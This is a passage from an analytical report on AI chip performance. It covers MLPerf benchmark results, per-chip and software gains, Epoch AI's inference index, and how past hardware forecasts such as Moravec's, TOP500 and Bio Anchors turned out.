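| Server | 1,555,110 | 1,096,770 |
| Interactive | 250,634 | 677,199 |

On DeepSeek-R1, the interactive score is a tenth of the offline score. The scores come from several entries, which may differ in size or software. These differences could explain why GPT-OSS-120B scores higher with time limits than without them.

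Entrants in the closed division must all run the same model, so differences in their scores come from hardware and software. The open division lets them change the model or the method. Companies run the tests themselves and submit the results for review by other entrants. In insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025), MLCommons describes the inference suite as open-source and peer-reviewed. Anyone can filter the results in an interactive table. MLCommons sometimes modifies entries after publication, so researchers should note when they downloaded them. MLCommons also publishes short statements from the entrants, and its *MLPerf Training v6.0 Results Discussion* (2026) says that these are not its own views.

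### Speed per chip

Llama 3.1 405B is a good task for measuring progress because it was in three successive training rounds, from v5.0 to v6.0. Between the first two, Nvidia's best time on its Blackwell chips improved 2.7-fold, according to NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*, with twice as many chips. Therefore

speedup per chip = 2.7 ÷ 2 = 1.35

Both results used the same generation of chip, so the peak speeds on the datasheet were the same. Nvidia attributes the gain per chip to NVFP4, its 4-bit number format. If the earlier run used 8-bit numbers, the switch doubled the peak speed available to the program, but training became only about a third faster, probably because memory and communication between chips also limit its speed.

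The true gain was probably a little higher, because chips in a larger system spend more time waiting for each other. AMD's inference results for its MI355X chip suggest how large this loss is. A chart in Wccftech's *MLPerf v5.1 AI Inference Benchmark Showdown* shows 93,045 tokens a second on Llama 2 70B for 8 chips and 648,248 for 64. Output per chip fell 13%, from 11,631 to 10,129 tokens a second, or about 4.5% for each doubling in system size. Correcting for a loss of 4.5% would raise the training gain from 1.35 to 1.41. The loss in training could be larger, since thousands of chips have to work on one model together.

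New chips add to this. In Training v6.0, systems with Nvidia's GB300 were up to 1.6 times as fast as systems with the same number of the older GB200 (NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*). The B200 and B300 are the same two designs in a different type of server, and SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* gives their 4-bit peaks as 9,000 and 13,500 TFLOP/s, a 1.5-fold rise. The 8-bit peak didn't rise. The training speedup gives some support to Epoch AI's price index, which seems to count the GB300's extra 4-bit speed. But 1.6 is the best case, and the GB300's larger memory may explain part of it.

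If the best case applied to Llama 3.1 405B, the two gains would combine to about 2.2-fold (1.35 × 1.6) in the year from v5.0 to v6.0. At the growth rates that Epoch AI and Del Sozzo and colleagues found for 16-bit peak speed, a chip would gain 1.36-fold or 1.62-fold in a year. But that one year included both a new chip and a new number format, so it is a poor basis for estimating a trend.

Measured speed doesn't always rise as much as peak speed. In Wccftech's chart, eight B200s process 2.1 times as many tokens as eight of Nvidia's older H200s. The 16-bit peak rose by about the same factor, 2.2. But the B200's 4-bit peak is about 4.5 times the H200's 8-bit peak, more than double the measured gain. The chart is labelled as open division, so the entrants may not have run identical models.

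Anyone repeating these calculations should take the chip type from the results table rather than a company's summary. For the largest run on another model, DeepSeek-V3, one Nvidia page lists 8,192 GB300s and another lists 8,192 GB200s.

### How much is software

Nvidia and AMD both advertised roughly threefold gains in Inference v6.0. The Decoder points out that Nvidia's 2.7-fold gain came from better software on the same hardware, while AMD's 3.1-fold gain came from a new chip. Nvidia's baseline was its results from about six months earlier. Even if peak speed grew 62% a year, it would rise only 27% in that time.

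Software can affect performance more than a new generation of chips does. Red Hat, which sells software for running AI models, says its best B200 result on the image-and-text model Qwen3-VL beat the top B300 result by 50% in the server scenario. The B300's peak 4-bit speed is 1.5 times the B200's. If the two systems had the same number of chips, Red Hat's system achieved 2.25 times (1.5 × 1.5) as much throughput per unit of peak speed as the B300 system.

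Output per chip also depends on the rest of the system. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a test by the companies WEKA and Nebius, in which eight B300s served 512 coding sessions at a time for eight hours. Storing the processed text of earlier turns on shared drives raised output per chip 3.7-fold. Without the drives, 60% of the chips' work on reading input was repeating earlier calculations. WEKA sells storage, so it had a reason to pick a workload that needs a lot of it, but long coding sessions are a common use of AI.

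These gains make it hard to tell from MLPerf when hardware improved. A new chip often enters with immature software, and its later scores include a year or two of tuning. Comparing two chips in the same round helps only partly, because the older chip's software has been tuned for longer. The tuning may also not carry over to ordinary use. The research firm SemiAnalysis objects in *About InferenceX* that participants often submit software built for the benchmark itself, a problem SPEC has had with compilers. SemiAnalysis runs a competing test, and its criticism doesn't apply to every result, since Red Hat's entries used vLLM, a free and widely used program.

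### Gaps in the record

MLPerf Training v6.0 had 95 systems from 24 organisations, according to BriefGlance's *Beyond the Hype* (2026). They used 13 kinds of accelerator, while Epoch AI's hardware catalogue has over 180. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* notes that only Nvidia's platform had entries in all seven training tests. Google submitted nothing to Inference v6.0, and taekim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* indicates that this was not the first time. Companies can choose the tests that suit them, so the missing results are probably worse on average than the published ones.

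MLCommons also replaces its tasks quickly, which keeps the tests relevant but shortens the series available for measuring a trend. The training suite had seven tests in both v5.1 and v6.0, but v6.0 replaced object detection and a test on graph-structured data with two language models, so only five tests are common to both rounds. Version 6.1 of the inference suite, from September 2026, added tests of AI agents and of systems that look up documents before they answer (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Benchmarks That Beat Peak FLOPS*). It also included the first results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems and an AMD entry with 512 chips (Schilling, 2026, *MLPerf Inference v6.1*).

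MLPerf results don't include prices, so calculating performance per dollar requires another source. InferenceX does estimate costs, and its main measure is the total cost of ownership in dollars per million tokens, according to Tom's Hardware. InferenceX's test for AI agents, AgentX, came out in August 2026 and runs continuously on over 1,000 chips (SemiAnalysis). In a November comparison, Amazon's Trainium3 was 4% faster than Nvidia's GB300 and gave up to 2.28 times as much performance per dollar, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026). If both figures come from the same setting, nearly all of the advantage per dollar comes from the assumed costs, which differ by a factor of 2.2. The GB300 began producing its answers sooner.

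### Why serving agents gives such large ratios

An AI agent works through a task in many turns, and each turn adds to the text the model must process. MLPerf Endpoints, which MLCommons introduced in November 2026, tests this kind of work. In its recorded sessions, the median length of that text grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th, according to NVIDIA (2026). The test reports results for many numbers of simultaneous requests, because a system can serve more people if each gets slower responses. Nexithon Technologies reports that a Vera Rubin system produced 804 tokens a second at five simultaneous requests, or 161 for each user. At 1,536 requests it produced 48,929 tokens a second, but only 32 for each user, and one request in ten waited over nine seconds for its first token.

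Nvidia compared Vera Rubin with the GB300 on the language model Kimi K3, requiring at least 50 tokens a second for each user:

| | Vera Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 32 | 48 |
| Simultaneous requests | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second, whole system | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Tokens per second, each user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Wait for first token (90% of requests) | up to 4.7 s | up to 2.3 s |
| Stated power | 100.9 kW | 60 kW |

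Vera Rubin produced 410 tokens a second per kilowatt, 11 times the GB300's 37. Per chip, it produced 1,294 tokens a second, 28 times the GB300's 46. A Rubin chip's peak 4-bit performance is only about 2.5 times that of a GB300.

Part of the ratio comes from the choice of operating point. The GB300 was serving one request per chip at 56 tokens a second, so it might have served more requests before speeds fell to the limit of 50. Vera Rubin was already at that limit, and its users waited twice as long for the first token. Its results are also provisional, and reviewers may still change them. In August, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reported a gain per megawatt of up to 30-fold, instead of 11-fold, in Nvidia's own measurement of the same two kinds of system on agent work.

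Even so, ratios far above the rise in peak speed are what one should expect near a speed limit. To produce a token, a chip must read its share of the model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training) from memory, plus the stored context of each conversation. It can read the weights once for all its conversations, but each conversation has its own context. If arithmetic is not the bottleneck and everything fits in memory,

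conversations per chip = (bandwidth × time per token − weights) ÷ context per conversation

Suppose each chip holds 60 gigabytes of weights and must read all of them, plus 5 gigabytes per conversation, each time it gives every user another token. Users want 50 tokens a second, or one every 20 milliseconds. A hypothetical old chip that reads 3.5 terabytes a second can read 70 gigabytes in that time, enough for two conversations. A new chip that reads 8 terabytes a second can read 160 gigabytes, enough for 20. The new chip serves ten times as many conversations with 2.3 times the bandwidth. If users wanted 60 tokens a second, the old chip couldn't read the weights in time to serve any conversations, and the ratio of conversations served would be infinite.

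Fast links between chips help in a similar way. If the same model is spread over 72 chips instead of eight, each chip's share of the weights falls from 60 gigabytes to under 7, so the new chip can serve about 31 conversations instead of 20. This works only if the chips can exchange results quickly enough.

### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI has built an index around these effects. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, adds memory and communication between chips to the usual measure of arithmetic speed. These additions matter because, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, inference performance can improve much more than FLOP/s does. The index uses a model to estimate how much agent work a chip could handle, without running the chip. It can cover hardware that never appears in MLPerf, but an error in its assumptions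 affects every chip it rates.

Nexithon Technologies reports two of the index's results. A GB300 has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100, though only 2.5 times its 8-bit speed. A GB300 in a rack that links 72 chips also has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a server that links eight. The two use the same silicon, so a catalogue of chip specifications would show almost no difference between them.

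According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, which combines the index with Epoch's chip sales data, the world's agent capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips made up more of the total, so agent capacity per unit of computing rose 1.8-fold (4.6 ÷ 2.6).

In a simplified world with only H100s and GB300s, raising the GB300 share of all computing from 30% to 62% would produce the 1.8-fold gain. For each unit of 8-bit speed, a GB300 has 25 ÷ 2.5 = 10 times the inference capacity of an H100, so average capacity per unit would rise from 3.7 to about 6.6 times that of an H100. This source of growth would run out once nearly every chip was a GB300. Agent capacity could then keep growing faster than computing only if later chips again improved more in memory and links than in arithmetic, or if developers linked them in larger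 groups.

The 4.6-fold figure also depends on uncertain sales estimates, and it describes what the chips could do if they all ran agents, though many are training models or doing other work. The figure would probably change with a different target speed or conversation length, as the ratios between Nvidia's systems do.

AgentX measurements could test parts of the index. The benchmark runs on both B300 servers and GB300 racks, so its data could show whether a rack's larger group of chips gives each chip about 1.9 times the capacity on similar work. The GB300's 25-fold gain over the H100 is harder to check because SemiAnalysis names the H200, but not the H100, among the chips it tests. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more and faster memory, so if the index is right, the GB300's measured advantage over the H200 should be smaller than 25-fold.

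## Forecasts made from these records and how they turned out

Extending a fitted growth rate past the last data point gives a forecast, but estimating how wrong that forecast could be is harder. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured forecast errors by forecasting the costs of 53 technologies from many past dates, using only the data available at each date.

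### A random walk with drift

In Farmer and Lafond's model, the logarithm of cost changes every year by a steady amount plus a random shock:

ln cost this year = ln cost last year + μ + shock

The drift, μ, is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. The shocks have a standard deviation of K, and their effect on price is permanent. If a shortage raises prices by 20%, the next forecast starts from the higher price, whereas a fitted trend line would predict that prices fall back to the line.

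The estimate of drift over the last m years needs only two data points:

μ = (ln latest cost − ln cost m years earlier) ÷ m

To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond add τ × μ to the latest value. The variance of the error is then

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term grows because new shocks keep accumulating. The second comes from error in the estimated drift, which repeats in every year of the forecast. This second term shrinks as the record gets longer.

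Farmer and Lafond collected data on 66 technologies and used the 53 whose costs clearly fell. Most of the 53 are chemicals. Only four are computer or electronic hardware (transistors, memory chips, hard disks and laser diodes), and none is a series of processor speeds. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each using only the five latest yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

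The likely reason is that shocks in neighbouring years tend to go the same way. Farmer and Lafond therefore let each year's change include a fraction θ of the previous year's shock, which gives a variance of

K² × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)] ÷ (1 + θ²)

With θ = 0.63, the predicted errors match the actual ones well at nearly every horizon. This is partly because Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to fit these same errors; the average estimate from the individual series is only about 0.25. Still, they had to fit all 20 horizons with a single value. Beyond 11 years, costs tended to fall a little more slowly than forecast, but few of the records are long enough to test this.

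The cost of a transistor makes a good worked example, with μ = −0.50, K = 0.24 and 38 years of data, so m = 37. For ten years ahead:

- The central forecast is a change of −0.50 × 10 = −5.0 in the logarithm, so the cost falls e⁵ = 148-fold.
- The simple formula multiplies K² by 10 + 100/37 = 12.7. With θ = 0.63, the multiplier is 22.9.
- The standard deviation is 0.24 × √22.9 = 1.15.
- Two standard deviations either way is ±2.30, a factor of 10. The 95% range therefore runs from a 15-fold fall to a 1,480-fold one.

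The same method gives a rough range for GPUs. In the 2022 catalogue study, FP32 performance per dollar grew by 0.282 a year over 15 years. That study doesn't report K, but Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are also more erratic, with K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × the yearly improvement. This formula gives K ≈ 0.23 for GPUs.

| Ten-year forecast | Central gain | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
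| Transistors, 37 yearly changes | 148-fold | 15 to 1,480 |
| Transistors, last 5 changes only, same μ and K | 148-fold | 5 to 4,500 |
| GPU performance per dollar, 15 years | 17-fold | 1.3 to 220 |

A ten-year forecast of GPU performance per dollar could therefore miss by a factor of 13 without anything unusual happening. Production data may not help much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares these forecasts with ones from Wright's law, which ties cost to the number of units made so far. The two kinds of forecast usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts.

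### Moravec's $1,000 brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, predicted that computers as powerful as a brain would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. He based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, which detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or 1,000 MIPS in all. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain.

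In 1998, Moravec predicted that computer hardware would match the human brain in the 2020s. He thought performance was already doubling every year, but his date left room for a slowdown. AI researchers had machines of about 500 MIPS, so reaching his target of 100 million MIPS would take 17.6 doublings. At one doubling a year they would have reached it in 2015, and at one every 18 months in 2024.

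Moravec's date was about right for GPUs, if one counts peak speed and ignores the rest of the computer, but CPUs fell far short of the target of 100 million MIPS. A CPU with 16 cores at 5 gigahertz that completes four instructions per cycle does 320,000 MIPS, about 1/300 of the target. For GPUs, the target has to be converted to FLOP/s. Grace (2015) treated 2.3 million MIPS as about one TFLOP/s, which makes the target about 43 TFLOP/s. At the record-low launch price of 2017, 3 cents per GFLOP/s, $1,000 worth of graphics cards already had a peak of 33 TFLOP/s in FP32.

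In April 2015, Grace read a forecast price of $1 per GFLOP/s off Moravec's graph and estimated the real price at $3. But graphics cards had offered FP32 performance for 13.5 cents per GFLOP/s as early as 2011, so the forecast was either slightly too optimistic or far too pessimistic, depending on the hardware.

By 2009 Moravec had moved his date to 20 to 30 years away, apparently because costs were falling more slowly, according to AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*. AI Impacts knew of no evidence of a slowdown. Coyle and Hampton later found one in CPUs, so Moravec seems to have been right about the chips on his original list. The forecast held up because of GPUs, which weren't on that list.

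### The petaflop on time, the exaflop late

The TOP500 record gave a good forecast of the first petaflop machine. The fastest machine on the list ran at 280.6 teraflop/s in November 2006, after 13 years in which the top speed grew 88% a year. At that rate, the top speed would pass a petaflop in November 2008. HPCwire's *Run-Up to Petaflops* (2008) reported in June 2008 that a machine had done so, five months before the forecast date.

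The same method failed for the exaflop. *Supercomputers* (Meuer and Gietl) gives the record in June 2012 as 16.32 petaflop/s, which means growth of 93% a year since 1993. At that rate, the remaining 61-fold rise would take another 6.2 years, until late 2018. *U.S. building next wave of supercomputers* (Thibodeau) also reported an expected date of around 2018, based on the development of processors. But the fastest listed machine in June 2018 reached only 122.3 petaflop/s (TOP500, 2018), about a seventh of what the trend implied for that month. The first exascale machine was listed in June 2022, so the rise took ten years instead of six.

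The processors were not the main problem. *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015) separated the speed of each processor from the number of processors in a machine, for new systems without accelerators or other special processors.

| Growth a year | Before 2008 | After 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed per processor | 45% | 45% |
| Processors per machine | 29% | 7% |
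| The two combined | 87% | 55% |
| Speed of the 500th machine | 91% | 55% |

Machines had been getting faster partly because buyers kept ordering bigger ones, and this stopped around 2008. In 2012 the slowdown still did not show in the speed of the top-ranked machine, but someone who had also looked at the 500th machine could have predicted that progress at the top would slow too.

Strohmaier and colleagues calculated that the newer rate would give a 100-fold gain in 11 years, compared with 1,000-fold at the earlier rate. Actual growth was even slower, with the top machine becoming 65 times as fast from June 2015 to November 2026 and the 500th only 17 times as fast. The researchers had warned that the end of Moore's law would slow growth further, and the list is also now missing many machines that would qualify for it.

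### Epoch's ceiling for GPUs

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, from 2022, doesn't simply extend a trend. It predicts when GPU performance will stop rising. Its model, fitted to 1,948 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021, calculates FP32 speed without tensor cores from two quantities:

log₁₀ FLOP/s = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀ cores − 0.40 × log₁₀ process size

Process size is the nanometre figure that manufacturers use to name a generation of chips. For Nvidia's A100, with 6,912 cores and a 7-nanometre process, the formula gives about 18 TFLOP/s, close to the actual 19.

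Epoch AI extends the trends in transistor size and number of cores until each reaches a limit. Transistors would stop shrinking first, at a process size of around 1.5 nanometres in the middle of Epoch's range. Designers could still add cores by using fewer transistors in each, until the cores became too small to work well. The median date is 2030 for the first limit and 2033 for the second. The speed of top GPUs, which had been doubling every 2.69 years, would level off between 100 and 1,000 TFLOP/s.

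Nvidia's Rubin reached 130 TFLOP/s in FP32 in 2026, so performance has entered the predicted range, but it is too early to tell whether it will stop there. The range was out of date almost immediately as a ceiling for AI chips, because FP32 speed on ordinary cores was no longer what mattered most to AI developers. The H100, released in the same year as the forecast, does 989 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic on its tensor cores, and Rubin does 4,000.

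### Physical limits or past trends

Some forecasts start from physics because a trend line doesn't show where progress must stop. An exponential fitted to transistor sizes, if extended far enough, gives transistors smaller than an atom. Energy sets another limit, which Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* traces to thermodynamics. Smaller transistors take less energy to switch, and below some point random heat can switch them by accident. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu suggest in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that AI training runs of more than 10³⁵ operations would probably need radically different hardware, such as adiabatic circuits, which recover much of the energy that ordinary circuits lose as heat.

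Moravec replies that engineers have heard such warnings before. In the mid-1970s, articles warned that chip features of 3 micrometres were close to the wavelength of the light that formed them, and that chips would overheat. They also warned that each component depended on so few implanted impurity atoms that random variation in their number would soon make most components faulty. Manufacturers switched to shorter wavelengths, lowered voltages and found better insulators, and progress sped up. Many of the solutions already existed in research laboratories but went unused until someone had a reason to pay for them. In 1996, a new round of articles predicted that progress in electronics would last perhaps another decade, citing features of 0.1 micrometres, electrons leaking through thin barriers, and heat again.

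Chips have shrunk far below 0.1 micrometres since then, so Moravec was right about size, but he gave too little credit to the warnings about heat. Clock rates stopped rising between 2000 and 2005, within the decade those articles had given. Designers worked around this by adding cores and later by using GPUs, rather than with the quantum interference components that Moravec expected in chips by about 2008. A limit can therefore end one trend without ending another, so a forecast has to specify which measure it is about.

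The location of the limit is also uncertain. Epoch AI calls process size a "made-up term", related to the dimensions of a transistor but not equal to any of them, so the width of an atom is an unreliable limit for it. Epoch defends using process size in place of transistor dimensions by showing that the two have shrunk at similar rates, though it had little data on the newest type of transistor. The model also leaves out stacking circuits in layers. Recent trends seem the better guide for the next five years or so, but a forecast for the 2040s that ignores the limits is hard to justify.

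### Hardware prices inside forecasts of AI

For the 2020 report on AI timelines known as Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra had to forecast the price of computation decades ahead. Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ operations in 2025 and that the price would halve every 2.5 years, so operations per dollar would grow 32% a year. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra spent relatively little time on this forecast.

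It has held up fairly well. An H100 that cost $26,000 in 2025 and ran for three years (95 million seconds) at a third of its 16-bit peak would do

989 × 10¹² × ⅓ × 95 million ÷ 26,000 = 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar

That is three times Cotra's figure, and including the cost of servers, networking and electricity would narrow the gap. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, written in 2023, projected 6 × 10¹⁸ for 2025 by extending an Epoch AI estimate for the best GPU. This is 15 times Cotra's figure, probably because it assumes chips always run at their peak. Cotra's assumed growth rate was also close to the 31% to 33% a year in the GPU catalogues, though below the 49% in Epoch's spending-weighted index.

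Cotra's long-run assumption is more doubtful. Bio Anchors assumes that prices will level off after improving by about six orders of magnitude from 2020. At $1,000 per GPU, Epoch's ceiling on GPU performance works out to between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations per dollar, only two or three orders of magnitude above Cotra's starting point. Tensor cores would add one or two more. Epoch itself gives 10²² to 10²³ operations per dollar, which would allow nearly as much improvement as Cotra assumes. But that is how many operations a whole GPU would do in three years, and Epoch seems to have forgotten to divide by the GPU's price. Epoch's limits therefore imply that prices will level off well before the point Cotra assumed.

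Cheaper hardware is only one part of such a forecast. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* also lists higher spending and algorithmic improvements that let developers get the same result with fewer operations. The growth factors multiply, so a forecast with the right hardware trend can still be far off if it is wrong about the other two.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the forecasts in Cotra's Bio Anchors report and a 2023 update by Tom Davidson with figures that John Crox took from Epoch AI. Effective computation for training AI was expected to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Spending and hardware prices were both close to the forecasts. Algorithms improved threefold a year instead of 1.3-fold, which accounts for about three quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Cotra had based the estimate for algorithms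 mainly on one study of image recognition, a fairly easy task on which researchers had already made the simplest improvements. With Epoch's numbers, Davidson's model predicts human-level AI in 2030 instead of 2043.
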